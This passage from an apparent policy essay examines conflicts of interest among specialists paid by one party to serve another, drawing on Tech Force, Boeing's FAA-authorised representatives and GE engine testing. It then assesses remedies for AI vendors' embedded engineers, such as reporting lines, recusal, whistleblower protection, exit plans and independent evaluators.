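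A civilian government programme called Tech Force raises the same question about less senior people. Its members will include technology company employees on one or two years of unpaid leave. US law bans outside pay for government service, on the principle that no official should "serve two masters". The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that members could still receive shares they had earned beforehand. It considered six factors, including whether the company does much business with the agency, whether the employee could influence the agency on its behalf, and whether the company would pay people outside government similarly.

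In the office's example, an employee receives stock units in December 2024 that become hers in quarterly instalments over three years. She joins an agency for 12 months in January 2026. A third of the units become hers that year and another third afterwards. If the original award was worth $300,000, she would gain about $20,000 from a 10% rise in the share price. Her agency could rarely move a large company's share price that much. The office was more concerned about small agencies and about companies that earn much of their revenue from one federal contract.

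The office's conclusion depends on the members staying out of matters that affect their companies and having no role in making policy. The office did not analyse the pay of top executives, so its conclusion does not directly support Detachment 201. Michael Fallings of the law firm Tully Rinckey called Tech Force "a dangerous path" and asked which employer someone working for both a company and the government would be more loyal to. Recusal cannot fully remove this concern, because an employee who plans to return to the company also has a career there to think about.

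### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Aviation has a longer history of manufacturers' employees acting for someone else. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to inspect aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but in this work they must represent the FAA's interests. The FAA gets inspectors who know the aircraft well without having to hire them.

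In June 2012, a Boeing employee gave a presentation on how to get an exception from a rule about cockpit alerts for the 737 MAX. Complying would have been expensive because it required a modern system that shows pilots which faults to deal with first. The House Transportation Committee found that the presentation called for "buy-in" from the authorised representatives, the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA later granted the exception. Some experts believe that the alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes. The presentation shows that someone at Boeing regarded the representatives as colleagues to win over, though it does not prove that any of them gave in.

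Some representatives failed to pass on what they knew. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House Transportation Committee's report. Another agreed to delay repairing the alert that warns when angle-of-attack sensors disagree, according to the committee's Democrats. The report blamed "inherent conflicts of interest" in the system (Fortune, 2020), though the committee's Republican leaders objected to the report.

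A case at Boeing's South Carolina factory shows more clearly how reporting lines can go wrong. FAA (2020) alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two inspection units reported to managers the FAA had not approved for that role. It also alleged that other Boeing managers, at least four according to Claims Journal (2020), pressured unit members or interfered with their work between September 2018 and May 2019. The FAA said this happened again in February 2020, during the inspection of a 787-9. The agency proposed penalties of $1.25 million, and Boeing replied that undue pressure "will not be tolerated".

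In both cases, the FAA found that the employees had done their duty despite the pressure and made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. These findings are the best evidence that a specialist paid by one side can serve another. However, a correct reporting line is not enough to prevent such pressure, since the pressure in 2020 came seven months after the faulty arrangement had ended.

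The proposed penalties did not end the practice. According to FAA (2025), at some point between September 2023 and February 2024 a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

These cases are probably a biased sample, because a representative who resists may leave a complaint to investigate, while an approval given under pressure can look the same as a proper one. They therefore can't show how often pressure succeeds. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA's 'cozy' relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout* reports that in an early 2020 survey of the FAA's own employees, 43% did not believe that the agency delegated authority appropriately.

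The two roles can conflict even without pressure from a manager. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a GE Aviation employee who had to test engines for the FAA and also prepare GE's engines to pass those tests. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". An AI company's engineer would be in much the same position if she helped a customer build a tool and then certified that the customer was using it within the company's limits.

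### How far experience supports the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies have been used somewhere, but that is weaker evidence that they work than a test comparing similar specialists with and without the remedy. None of the cases above includes such a comparison.

Written reporting lines have the longest record. They name the person who directs the specialist, assesses her work and can overrule her. The Boeing cases suggest that they help only if someone outside the company checks them. The FAA could examine Boeing's arrangements and propose a fine, but a hospital has no such power over a software vendor. It would need contract terms that let it see the reporting line and object to changes.

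**Pay that does not depend on usage** follows from the theory of agents with several tasks, but little is known about how it affects vendors' engineers. A vendor with 40 engineers could test it by randomly choosing 20 to receive a higher salary instead of an adoption bonus. After a year, it could compare how many system limitations each group had reported to customers and how serious they were. The vendor would have little reason to publish a bad result, so a group of large customers might have to ask for the trial.

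Recusal is common in government, and the Office of Legal Counsel considers that it largely eliminates an employee's ability to influence an agency on a company's behalf. This is a legal judgement rather than a measurement of what advisers do. A vendor's own engineer can't recuse herself from everything involving the vendor's product, because she is there to support it. She can recuse herself from decisions to renew or expand the contract, and should leave those to the operator's staff.

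GAO examined a related gap in 2008 and found that few of the ethics rules for federal employees applied to contractors' employees who worked alongside officials in Pentagon offices. Contractors commonly told staff to avoid conflicts with the company's interests, but seldom required them to disclose conflicts with their work for the Pentagon. Since 2011, federal rules have required contractors to screen employees who help agencies with purchasing for conflicts of interest. An engineer who only helps soldiers use a tool would generally fall outside those rules, although her advice may affect what the Army buys next.

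**A protected right to report** exists in part. US law forbids reprisals against defence contractors' employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. In March 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General upheld a complaint of reprisal against a logistics contractor, so employees can sometimes win such cases, although the law had not prevented the reprisal. House Oversight Committee Democrats argue that a Pentagon memo has since made it harder for whistleblowers to complain to the inspector general.

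This protection would not cover reports of most limits of an AI system. It is not illegal for a tool to work badly on scans from an older machine, for example, and an engineer may not know whether this endangers anyone. An operator could fill the gap with a contract term that lets any specialist report any limit to the operator's safety officer without the vendor's permission, and forbids the vendor from punishing her for it. On classified work, the contract would also have to name people with clearance to receive the report.

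**Exit plans** are easier for an operator to test. Gartner advises customers to agree on knowledge transfer, software ownership and departure terms before they sign. It also advises them to exit on time, even if the vendor offers to extend the work because the customer's staff are not ready. An operator can test its plan by adding an update and a simulated fault to the two-week trial suggested earlier, in which the specialist does not correct failures. This shows whether the operator could manage alone, but not whether the engineers have told it everything they know.

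**Independent evaluators** can look for what the engineers leave out. In the Maven project, a separate company tested the software continuously, and METR's investigation of Anthropic includes interviews with employees. But evaluators depend on someone for money and access. An operator that pays for the evaluation should therefore make sure its contract with the developer gives it the right to run the tests and to read the results before the developer can edit them. Evaluators who visit only occasionally will miss repairs that engineers make by hand, unless the operator requires the engineers to log them.
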